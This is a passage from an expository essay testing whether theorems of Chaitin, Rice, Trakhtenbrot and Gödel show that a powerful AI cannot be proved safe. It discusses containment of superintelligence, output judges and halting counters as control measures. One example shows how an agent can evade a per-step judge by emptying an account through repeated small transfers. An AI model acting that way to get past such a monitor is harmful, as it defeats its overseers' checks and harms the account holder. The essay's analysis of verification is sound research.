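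The proof uses a program that goes through all the proofs in F in order of length until it finds one whose last line has the form "K(*x*) > *c*" for some particular *x*, then prints that *x* and stops. Suppose the instructions for generating and checking proofs in F take up 100,000 bits, and let *c* be 101,000. Writing 101,000 in binary takes 17 bits, so the whole program is about 100,017 bits long. If the program found such a proof, it would print *x*, so the complexity of *x* would be at most about 100,017. But F is sound, so the complexity of *x* would also have to be more than 101,000. This is a contradiction, so F contains no such proof.

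The reasoning resembles the puzzle of "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that names the number in twelve words. The figure of 100,000 bits is invented, but any other would work. Writing down *c* takes only about log₂ *c* bits, so a large enough *c* exceeds the length of the program.

If somebody tosses a coin a million times, the complexity of the record is almost certainly above 999,000 bits. F can prove, by counting programs, that nearly all million-bit strings are that complex, but it cannot prove this about any particular string. Proving that K(*x*) is at most 5,000 only requires a 5,000-bit program that prints *x*.

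The theorem shows only that F cannot prove high complexity. To prove that *x* is complex, F would have to rule out every shorter program, including some that run forever, even though F cannot prove that they do. A proof that an AI is safe does not have to show that no shorter program would do the same job. The theorem therefore gives no direct support to premise 3, although Legg later used its method for a result about powerful predictors.

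### Whether theorems can outweigh axioms

Chaitin thought the theorem pointed to something much broader. In *Godel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) argued that nobody can derive a theorem from axioms that contain less information than it does. He compared doing so to getting a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms. This principle would give premise 3 a precise basis. The axioms of ZFC fit on a page, while the program of a powerful AI might take up many billions of bits, so a theorem about that program might contain too much information to be proved from those axioms.

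Chaitin called this a heuristic principle. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) states it as W(T) ≥ W(ψ) whenever a theory T proves a statement ψ, where W assigns a weight to each. If weight means Kolmogorov complexity, the principle is false, because Peano Arithmetic proves "*n* + 1 = 1 + *n*" for every number *n*. When *n* has a billion random digits, the theorem is enormously complex, but it still follows from a few short axioms.

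Chaitin knew of this counterexample and weakened the principle to say that nobody can prove a theorem more complex than the axioms "and know that one has done this". This weaker principle is very close to the theorem about K, and it is no obstacle to proving an AI safe. At worst, someone who proved an AI safe would be unable to prove that their theorem was more complex than the axioms, which they don't need to do.

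In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Calude and Jürgensen restored the original principle by measuring a statement's complexity minus its length. On this measure, "*n* + 1 = 1 + *n*" stays low however long *n* is, because its complexity grows no faster than its length. They proved that for any sound theory of the usual kind there is a bound N such that no statement measuring above N can be proved in the theory.

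The proof uses only the grammar of formulas. A formula has to follow rules, such as closing every bracket it opens, which makes it a little more compressible than an arbitrary string of symbols. Its complexity therefore can't be much greater than its length. But unprovable formulas follow the same rules. If *s* is a theorem, then "not *s*" has no proof in a consistent system, yet it is only one symbol longer, and its complexity relative to its length is almost exactly the same. Comparing complexity with length therefore cannot explain why some statements have no proof.

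Calude and Jürgensen also concluded that the chance that a true sentence of length *n* has a proof falls to zero as *n* grows. This does not show that the truth about an AI's friendliness, which would surely take a long sentence to state, almost certainly has no proof. They counted theorems as a share of all strings of *n* symbols, most of which are gibberish. Among grammatical sentences, the provable ones keep a fixed share, because putting "0 = 0 or" in front of any sentence gives a theorem only a few symbols longer. Designers also do not choose at random which sentence to prove, so the odds for a random sentence need not apply to theirs.

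*Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) looked for other measures that satisfy the principle. Even with such a measure, the sceptic would still have to show that the statement of a particular AI's friendliness is more complex, by that measure, than the axioms.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, attacked the idea that the complexity of a theory's axioms measures what the theory can prove. A theory whose axioms are a huge random collection of equations such as 7 = 7 and 4,802 = 4,802 is very complex but almost useless, and all of it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. Chaitin's comparison with weights also confuses the complexity of the axioms' text, which is their weight, with the complexity that a statement ascribes to something else, which is what his theorem limits. The sentence "K(*x*) > 10¹⁰⁰" ascribes enormous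 complexity to *x*, but the sentence itself can be quite short if *x* has a short name.

Raatikainen also showed that the limit *c* depends on how programs are numbered. He measured complexity by a program's position in a numbered list instead of its length in bits. For any sound theory, he could construct a list in which the theory cannot prove that any number has a complexity above zero. Position 0 in this list goes to a program that searches for such a proof and prints the number it is about. If the search succeeded, program 0 would print that number, so the number's complexity would be zero and the theory would have proved something false. Choosing a different list can make *c* arbitrarily large.

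Raatikainen admitted that these lists are artificial, and the choice of language matters less when length is measured in bits. But one of his arguments doesn't depend on an unusual numbering. Adding thousands of complicated definitions to a simple theory makes its text far more complex without changing the facts it can prove about the original subject, so its limit *c* stays the same.

Debate has continued over what Chaitin's theorem shows about where unprovable truths come from in general. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, examined a newer strategy for defending Chaitin's claims, based on later refinements of the theorem. Even if Chaitin is right, showing that a given program's safety is unprovable would take a further argument.

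### A complex program with an easy proof, and a simple program with none

A very complex program can have a property that is easy to prove. Suppose a program contains a billion random bits. It takes an input, performs an elaborate calculation with the bits, and stores the result. Its last step replaces the result with 0 and prints it. The program's text has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a billion bits, since no much shorter program could reproduce the random bits. But the proof that it never prints anything except 0 takes one line, because only the last step prints anything and it can only print 0.

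The random bits make no difference to what this program does, so a one-line program that always prints 0 could replace it. Suppose a second version instead prints one of the stored bits, chosen by the number the user types in. Now every bit matters, and no much shorter program could do the same job, but it is still obvious that the program will never print 2. A proof can also take account of every bit. To prove that the number of ones is even, a computer could count them, and an ordinary machine can easily handle a proof with a few billion steps. The proof that neither version prints 2 does require that the rest of the program cannot alter the printing step. If the random bits were instructions that could rewrite that step, the proof would fail, which is why self-modification causes more trouble than complexity.

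By contrast, some very simple programs have properties that even ZFC set theory cannot prove, assuming it is consistent. The smallest known example, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, is a Turing machine with 215 states. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table with one row for each state. This one searches through all possible proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine will run for ever, but ZF cannot prove this, because the proof would amount to a proof of ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. ZFC cannot prove it either, because adding the axiom of choice does not change what set theory can prove about whether a machine halts.

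Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described the first such machine in 2016, with 7,910 states, and by August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced the number to 432. Four successively smaller machines followed within eleven days in October 2026, two of them with the help of ChatGPT. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the last, and Claude helped turn the result into a form that a computer can check. ZF is strong enough to settle whether any machine with five states or fewer halts, so the smallest machine it cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it has no more than 20.

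The table of a 215-state machine with two symbols has 2 × 215 = 430 entries. Each entry is either an instruction to halt or a combination of a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so there are 1 + 2 × 2 × 215 = 861 possibilities for each. Therefore 430 × log₂ 861, or about 4,200 bits, are enough to describe the whole machine, roughly as much as 525 letters of plain text. The program with the billion random bits is more than 200,000 times as long, but the proof that it never prints 2 is very simple.

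Small programs can also raise hard questions without going beyond ZFC. Dvořák, Weber and Leng (2024) discussed a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Its table has 25 rows, so it is not highly complex in size or Kolmogorov complexity. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and has remained unproved for more than 250 years.

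A sceptic could reply that both machines behave in complex ways, whatever the length of their tables. But if "highly complex" just means that people cannot prove what the system will do, premise 3 is true by definition, and premise 2 assumes what the sceptic set out to show. To avoid this, the sceptic needs a measure of complexity that someone can apply to an AI before knowing whether a proof exists, and a reason to think that a high score rules out a proof of friendliness.

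The difficulty of such a proof probably depends less on the AI's total complexity than on how much of the AI the proof must examine and how those parts affect one another. If the goals sit in one readable component that nothing else can change, the rest of the system can be as complex as its designers like. In a neural network, the goals, if it has any, may be spread over billions of learned numbers, and nobody yet knows how to find a small part of the network that would show whether it is friendly. That is a good reason to expect a proof about such a network to be very hard, and perhaps to build a different kind of AI. But the problem concerns one kind of design and the limits of current understanding, so it does not support a claim about every powerful AI.

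## Rice's theorem and the missing general test for safety

Rice's theorem matches the wording of premise 3 more closely than any other theorem, because it concerns non-trivial properties and rules out one way of establishing them. It builds on Turing's discovery that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes the text of any program and an input, and correctly reports whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such an algorithm, called Halts, existed, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program *p* and runs Halts to check whether *p* would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

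When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if Halts reports that it will stop, and stops if Halts reports that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no algorithm can do what Halts was supposed to do.

The proof shows that every proposed test fails on at least one program. But the program it constructs is unusual, because it contains the test and does the opposite of what the test predicts. Another test might handle that program correctly and fail on a different one. Nothing in the proof suggests that it is usually hard to show that a program written for an ordinary job will stop.

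### Rice's theorem and its proof

Suppose a company advertises a scanner that takes any program and reports whether running it will ever delete the user's photographs. To see why no such scanner can always be right, take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *a* on *i*, sealed off so that nothing *a* does can affect the rest of the computer.
2. Delete the photographs.

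The new program deletes the photographs if *a* stops, but never reaches that step if *a* runs for ever. The scanner's report on the new program would therefore show whether *a* stops. Since this works for every *a* and *i*, anyone who owned the scanner could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

Rice's theorem extends the result to properties of what programs compute. Two programs that give the same results for the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, either both have such a property or both lack it. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can correctly report, for every program, whether it has the property.

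The proof uses a program called Silent, which runs for ever on every input without producing anything. Suppose first that Silent lacks P and that some program *b* has it. For any *a* and *i*, we can write a program T that first runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then runs *b* on T's own input. If *a* stops on *i*, T computes what *b* computes, so T has P. If *a* never stops, T produces nothing on any input, like Silent, so T lacks P. A test for P would therefore reveal whether *a* stops. If Silent has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P, and a test for one is also a test for the other.

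Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the theorem for sets of numbers that programs can list. He recognized that individual cases could still be solvable, writing, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

His paper also shows that, for some properties, a general method can confirm one answer but not the other. If a program is going to delete the photographs, anyone can confirm it by running a copy on a spare computer and waiting. But Rice proved that no general method can confirm a non-trivial property in this way if a program that produces nothing has that property. A program that produces nothing is safe, so no general method can confirm the safety of every safe program while never approving an unsafe one, even if the method is allowed to run for ever on the unsafe ones. It follows that some safe programs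 cannot be proved safe in any given sound formal system.

A designer can still have a test that never approves an unsafe program, as long as it may reject some safe ones. The crudest version rejects everything. A more useful one rejects any program that comes without a machine-checkable proof of safety. Similarly, the compilers for many programming languages reject a program that might try to add a number to a piece of text, even if the faulty line would never run. Rice's theorem guarantees that a cautious test will reject some safe programs, which is a drawback for the designer but not a danger to anyone else.

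### What "non-trivial" means

A property is non-trivial in Rice's sense if some programs have it and others do not, regardless of how important it is or how hard it is to establish in a given case. Printing the letter A at some point is non-trivial, while "either stops or runs for ever" is trivial because it is true of every program.

Rice's theorem applies to printing the letter A just as it applies to friendliness, although the everyday sense of "nontrivial" can make it seem to be only about deep properties. If the theorem meant that nobody could prove an AI friendly, it would also mean that nobody could prove that a one-line program prints the letter A.

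Premise 3 differs from the theorem in two other ways. It refers to highly complex systems, but the theorem has no condition about complexity. It also changes "no method works for every program" into "no method works for this program". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a method that fails on some programs may still work on this one.

### The theorem about superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; revised in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI far more intelligent than any human. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and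 allows it to act otherwise.

Such a strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. The paper doesn't define harm. It assumes only that at least one routine, HarmHumans, certainly harms people and finishes in a finite time, so the theorem holds for almost any definition of harm. The proof uses a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*, runs *T* on *I*, and then runs HarmHumans. Running *T* harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm causes harm if and only if *T* stops. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function can exist.

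Nobody would build HaltHarm, so Alfonseca and colleagues then needed to connect it to a superintelligence that someone might build. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal computer, that the state of the world can include any program such a computer could run, and that HarmHumans is among the operations available to it. From this they concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

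The paper's definition of containment makes this conclusion weaker than the title suggests. A control strategy must block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strategy that also blocked a few harmless actions would keep everyone safe, but it would not count as containment. The 2021 version starts from the assumption that people have confined the AI perfectly, and examines whether they could then verify that it was safe to let out. The theorem is about that verification, so it gives no reason to think the confinement would fail.

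The publicity did not make this distinction. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". In it, Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, explained that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already contained the AI. That would make the algorithm useless if the AI were running in the meantime. If people keep each AI switched off until its analysis ends, and reject any AI whose analysis misses a deadline, they lose some safe AIs but release no harmful one.

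The paper also argued that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, since "displays superintelligence" is another non-trivial property. But people don't need a test that works on every possible machine to recognise that a particular machine has solved problems no expert could solve.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In February 2021, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The paper accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out a test for arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that an operating system meets its specification, and they can write programs with such proofs in mind.

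An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports the reply. They compared the search for harmful programs with the search for busy beavers, machines that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No algorithm can identify every busy beaver, but they noted that this does not prevent people from settling the question for machines of a given size. At the time, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would never stop, but had not proved it. Mathematicians have since settled the halting question for every five-state machine.

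CSER's reply needs a refinement, because HaltHarm is itself a single, fixed program, yet no algorithm can tell which inputs will lead it to do harm. Studying one program at a time is therefore not enough to escape the theorem. The designer must also choose a program whose behaviour can be established for every input it might receive, such as the program with a billion random bits that can only print 0 or 1.

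The claim that a superintelligence would have to resemble HaltHarm depends on the assumption that it can run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues considered this unavoidable. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must take in the state of the world and use a programming language that can express any computation. But such a language can also express very simple programs, and most verified software is written in languages of this kind. A proof has to cover only the program that was written, not every program the language allows.

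CSER argued that designers could build an AI that surpasses humans at every task they routinely face without letting it run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It added that a sensible system would choose programs likely to finish and be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

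This is a good argument about what is possible, but developers have moved in the other direction. The leading AI agents of 2026 routinely write and run new programs. CSER also thought that writing a program whose outcome nobody could predict even in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true, but people have written programs out of ordinary curiosity whose outcomes nobody can yet predict, such as the 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

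An AI could also run arbitrary programs inside a restricted environment. A web browser does this whenever it opens a page that contains a program. No browser can tell in general whether such a program will finish, which is why browsers sometimes offer to close a page that has stopped responding. But if the browser carries out a page's instructions one at a time, and none of the instructions it recognises can open a file on the user's disk, then no page can read the user's files. Proving this requires checking the browser's own code, and the proof covers every page anyone will ever write. Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption about universal computers is true of the browser, since it can run any program, but the pages have no harmful operation available.

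The guarantee does not cover what happens when the results are used outside the restricted environment. If an AI runs a program that designs a bridge and then has the bridge built, the design could be dangerous even if the program never affected anything outside that environment. Engineers know how to check a bridge design without knowing how the program produced it, but nobody has such a check for a plan to reform a country's economy. If the AI adds the results to its own code, the original proof no longer applies to the program that is running.

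CSER warned that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and called this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues added a passage to the 2021 version accepting that approximate tests might work. In the best case, they wrote, people would face an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This error rate applies to a test that must give a verdict on every machine. A correct proof about one machine has no such error rate, though its assumptions may still be mistaken.

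### Computers with finite memory

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (Powell 2009), a post to the SL4 mailing list, summarised a published proof that the halting problem is solvable for a computer with finite memory. Such a computer has a finite number of possible states, *N*, where a state includes the contents of the memory and the processor. If the computer receives no input, each state determines the next, so a program that repeats a state is in a loop and will never stop. Any run longer than *N* steps must have repeated a state, so running the program for *N* + 1 steps is enough to decide whether it stops.

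The method can also check safety, and it works for computers that receive inputs. The checker maps all the states, with an arrow from each state for every possible input, and searches for a path from the starting state to one that sends a forbidden command. The search will end because the map is finite.

A general test exists in principle for programs with a fixed amount of memory, but it would take too long to run. One kilobyte holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps. The test also wouldn't cover an AI that can rent more storage, because its number of possible states isn't fixed.

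Powell disagreed that the method was impractical. He thought programmers could divide their code into small functions that each used a few megabytes at most, and that the possible states of one function would then fit on a large disk drive. But he mistakenly calculated the number of states by squaring the number of bits, when each extra bit doubles the number of states. For one megabyte, squaring gives about 70 trillion states, while the correct number has about 2.5 million digits.

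Dividing the program into parts is still good advice despite the mistake, as the stage-by-stage proof about the 64-bit adder shows. The number of states determines how long checking every state one by one would take, but how long a proof must be depends on how the parts fit together.

### Machines that always halt

Another way around this limit is to build only AI systems that are certain to halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues developed this idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), which builds on an earlier paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They call an AI aligned if a "judge" function approves its output for every input, and they agree that no algorithm can decide this for an arbitrary AI. They conclude that designers should build systems from components with proven properties, combined in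 ways that preserve those properties, instead of training a system and trying to verify it afterwards.

Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which always finishes because it performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle a computer could run the network on each of them and apply the judge to every output. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, *L* is 784 and the number of inputs is about 10²³⁶. Melo and colleagues accept that this is impractical. They suggest that a computer could check regions of inputs instead of single inputs, because such networks divide their inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula.

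Melo and colleagues also propose a much less demanding arrangement, in which a judge examines each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one prepared in advance. The proof that only approved outputs get through is short, and it doesn't depend on how the network works or how large it is. Writing the judge is difficult because, they say, it means putting human values into a form that a computer can apply.

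Knowing that a program always stops does not by itself make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues suggest that it does. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs some other program *a* for *n* steps in isolation, and deletes the user's photographs if *a* has stopped by then. It finishes for every *n*, but it deletes the photographs for some *n* if and only if *a* eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide whether programs of this kind are safe for all inputs. Rice noted in 1953 that restricting attention to functions that always give an answer does not help. The neural network's properties are decidable because, besides always stopping, it takes inputs of a fixed length.

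The difficulty returns when an AI agent runs a model in a loop. A language model on its own stops after a set number of steps, but the agent might continue indefinitely. The judge examines only one output at a time, so it could approve every step of an unsafe sequence. For example, if the judge approves any bank transfer below £1,000, an agent could empty an account with repeated transfers of £900.

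Melo and colleagues would therefore make the whole agent stop, for instance with a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest limiting the number of possibilities to about 2⁸⁰ and the number of final states to about 32, so that human specialists could examine each final state. A counter that the agent cannot alter would make it stop, but repeatedly restarting the agent would put it in a loop again.

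They also suggest giving the AI a goal function in which the cost of continuing to run eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter, because the AI will stop only if it pursues that goal, and Melo and colleagues are trying to establish whether an AI pursues the goal its designers specified. They are clear that even a guarantee of halting would not make an AI aligned. It would only make it possible, in principle, to determine whether a suitably limited system is aligned.

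### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In the latest reply to this escape, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a 1950 theorem by the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. A group of people, together with a list of who has whose phone number, is one example. A sentence such as "everybody has somebody's number" is true of some groups and false of others, and a computer can check it for any one group by going through the list. The theorem states that no algorithm can list all and only the sentences of this kind that are true of every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is one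 of them.

The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, a logical sentence can describe a complete run of M as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of the tape. The sentence states that the first row contains the input, that each later row follows from the one before according to M's table, and that M stops in some row. If M stops, its run uses finitely many moments and cells, so a finite grid fits the description. If M never stops, no finite grid fits, so the sentence's negation is true of every finite structure. An algorithm that could list all the sentences true of every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could run M while checking the list until either M stopped or the negation appeared.

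Gumbau Mezquita treats each possible hardware configuration as a finite structure and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But he states that exhaustive search can decide safety for one fixed finite structure. His answer to Melo and colleagues therefore does not rule out verifying one fixed machine. Nor does it rule out verification when a designer limits the machine's size, because an exhaustive search could in principle cover the finitely many configurations below the limit.

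Even with no limit on size, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. Some sentences have a proof that covers all sizes at once. The proof about the adder, for example, holds for a chain of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI needs the universal guarantee because it may modify itself into any configuration. This raises the separate question of whether a guarantee still holds after the AI modifies itself. He also points out that checking a single fixed machine can be impractically slow in the worst case, though not for every specification.

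He fairly describes the usual precautions, such as confining the AI or requiring a proof with every program, as each sacrificing some generality, speed or exactness. Anyone who insists on a proof will have to reject some safe designs, possibly including very capable ones, but neither Rice's theorem nor Trakhtenbrot's rules out a capable design that can be proved safe.

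## Gödel's theorems and safe programs that cannot be proved safe

Rice's work implies that for every sound formal system, there are safe programs that the system cannot prove safe. Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, make it possible to write down such a program and see why the system cannot prove it safe.

### The two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that is consistent, contains a small amount of arithmetic, and has axioms and proofs that a machine can check. Robinson arithmetic is enough. It has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction. For any such F, there is a statement in F's language that F neither proves nor disproves. Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

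The second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The usual proof needs slightly more arithmetic than Robinson's system has, but PA and ZFC have enough. The result also depends on how the consistency statement is written, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. The standard statement is "no number encodes a proof in F of 0 = 1". Rosser used an unusual definition of provability that agrees with the ordinary one for every consistent system, and F can prove a "consistency" statement based on his definition.

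Gödel's theorems do not apply to some useful theories. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and the standard theory of the real numbers are both complete, meaning they prove or disprove every statement in their language. An algorithm can settle any question in either theory. If a designer can state a safety claim using only addition and comparison, such as "a single transfer never takes an account below zero", Gödel's theorems are no obstacle to proving it.

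Gödel's proof begins by giving every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. F can then express facts about its own proofs as facts about whole numbers. Write Prov(*y*) for "some number encodes a proof in F of the formula with code *y*", and ⌜G⌝ for the code of a sentence G. A general construction called the diagonal lemma produces a sentence G for which F proves

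G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

In words, G is true if and only if F does not prove G. If F did prove G, a machine could check the proof, and F has enough arithmetic to carry out the same check, so F would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, F would then prove that G is false, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, and G is therefore true. If F is sound, it does not disprove G either.

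The second theorem comes from repeating this argument inside F, so F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent F can do.

### The contradiction-searching program

Suppose the designers of a control system have forbidden it to open valve 7. A program called Searcher goes through all the proofs in F in order of length. If it finds a proof of 0 = 1, it opens valve 7. Otherwise, it searches forever.

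Searcher is safe if and only if F is consistent, and F can prove this equivalence from Searcher's text. If F could prove that Searcher is safe, it could therefore also prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out for a consistent F. So if F is consistent, Searcher is safe but F cannot prove it. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a machine of this kind that halts instead of opening a valve, and the 215-state machine works the same way.

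Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, constructs a similar program from the safety checker. A gatekeeper allows a program to run only if it has a machine-checkable certificate of safety. Pérez-Acle's program searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, opens a safe. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe program. A gatekeeper whose certificates are always right therefore never certifies this program, which is safe because it would search forever without finding a certificate. The program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the checker's code. When the certificates are proofs in F, the statement that this program is safe corresponds to G.

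A consistent system can even prove that a safe program is unsafe. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is the new system, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. But the new system proves that the Searcher for PA will eventually open the valve, although it never will.

The opposite mistake, proving that an unsafe program never opens the valve, is impossible in a consistent system with basic arithmetic. If a program opens the valve at step 5,000, F can prove this by working through the 5,000 steps, so a proof that the valve stays shut would contradict it. For simple safety properties like this one, it is therefore enough to trust that F is consistent. Liveness properties require more than consistency, since a consistent but unsound system can prove that something will eventually happen when it never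 will.

### Getting the proof, or changing the program

F together with the axiom "F is consistent" proves in a few lines that Searcher is safe. Anyone who would switch on an AI because of a proof in F is already relying on this axiom being true, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including "this AI is safe". For PA, there are also independent grounds for the axiom. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 by extending induction beyond the whole numbers, and ZFC proves it too.

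The stronger system has its own Searcher, which looks for contradictions in that system, and the same is true however many axioms people add. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Matthew House built such a machine with 493 states in February 2026, for a theory well beyond ZFC. Each of these machines is a different program, so a designer who wants a proof about one does not have to deal with the rest. The designer does need a reason to believe the added axiom, because a system can also prove that Searcher is safe by simply assuming it.

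Changing the program is easier still. A program that loops for ever without doing anything has the same outward behaviour as Searcher, and F proves it safe immediately. Whether F can prove a program safe therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on what it does.

The same trick works for any program if we add a runtime guard, a small component that, like the judge Melo and colleagues proposed, discards any command to open valve 7. F can use the guard's code alone to prove that the guarded program is safe. If the original program was safe, the guard never discards anything, and the outward behaviour stays the same. So for any forbidden act that a simple component can recognise, every safe program has a version that behaves the same way and that F can prove safe. The safety proof doesn't require proving that the two versions behave alike, which F might be unable to do.

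The trick fails when no component can recognise the forbidden act, such as harming people. It also fails for some liveness properties, because some functions can be computed only by programs that F cannot prove will always finish.

### Whether a real AI would resemble Searcher

Searcher's one dangerous command depends on a question in logic unrelated to running a control system. No designer would have reason to write it that way, and anyone who found the line could delete it. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on self-referential ones, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This suggests that such programs seldom arise unless somebody builds them on purpose, though it is weak evidence about AI systems because random programs are not much like them.

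But unprovable statements do not have to be about proofs. By Goodstein's theorem, from 1944, certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero. The theorem can be proved in set theory, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot be proved in PA. A designer who worked only in PA could meet a truth like this, unprovable there but free of self-reference, and would have to move to a stronger system that mathematicians already use.

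An AI that searches for proofs and acts on them is closer to Searcher. Suppose an AI opens a valve whenever it finds a proof in F that opening it is safe. If F were inconsistent, the AI could find such a proof even when opening the valve is dangerous. To prove that the AI never opens the valve when it is dangerous, F would have to prove that its own proofs about the valve's safety are correct, and Löb's theorem limits when it can do that.

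Incompleteness can limit AIXItl, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2005. AIXItl considers many small programs, each of which chooses actions and estimates the reward it will earn. It uses a program only if it finds a formal proof that the program never overestimates its reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior", a set of starting beliefs chosen so that a fixed formal system can establish the results of only finitely many computations. With those beliefs, AIXItl may have to pass over good programs because it lacks proofs for them. This makes it less capable, but does not make the proofs it finds less reliable.

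### Good and bad uses of Gödel

Gödel's theorems do support some claims about AI safety. Gumbau Mezquita is right that whatever formal system a verifier uses, some safe programs cannot be proved safe in it. A proof of safety also depends on trust in the formal system, which the system cannot fully justify by itself. But the same is true of proofs about computer chips, and few people hesitate to use a chip because of it. The theorems can also legitimately serve as a comparison. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) likens its results to Gödel's, but makes clear that this is a historical analogy and that the results do not follow from his.

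The most common argument concludes that an AI's safety is unprovable because some truths are unprovable. This argument is incomplete because it doesn't show that the AI's safety is one of those truths. To complete it, someone would have to show that a proof of the AI's safety would also prove something that F cannot prove, such as F's own consistency. This is easy to show for Searcher, which was built for the purpose. Gumbau Mezquita shows that any adequate system leaves some truths about safety unproved, but he doesn't show that the safety of any particular useful AI is one of them.

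The forum question *Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?* makes a similar leap when it raises the possibility that Gödel's theorem already rules out any solution that relies on one formal system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) A reply on the same page calls incompleteness a real issue but says researchers know ways around it.

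Some other uses are mistaken. A statement with no proof in one system always has a proof in another, so Gödel did not find truths that nobody can prove. His theorem also doesn't apply to an AI just because the AI can do arithmetic, since a program that calculates with numbers is not a set of axioms about them. Gumbau Mezquita makes this mistake in writing that a general AI "contains" Peano Arithmetic. The theorem limits the system in which people write proofs, and people can still use incomplete systems such as ZFC to prove a great deal about programs that can run any computation. If an AI uses a formal system to produce theorems, incompleteness limits what the AI can prove in that system, but people may still be able to prove things about the AI.

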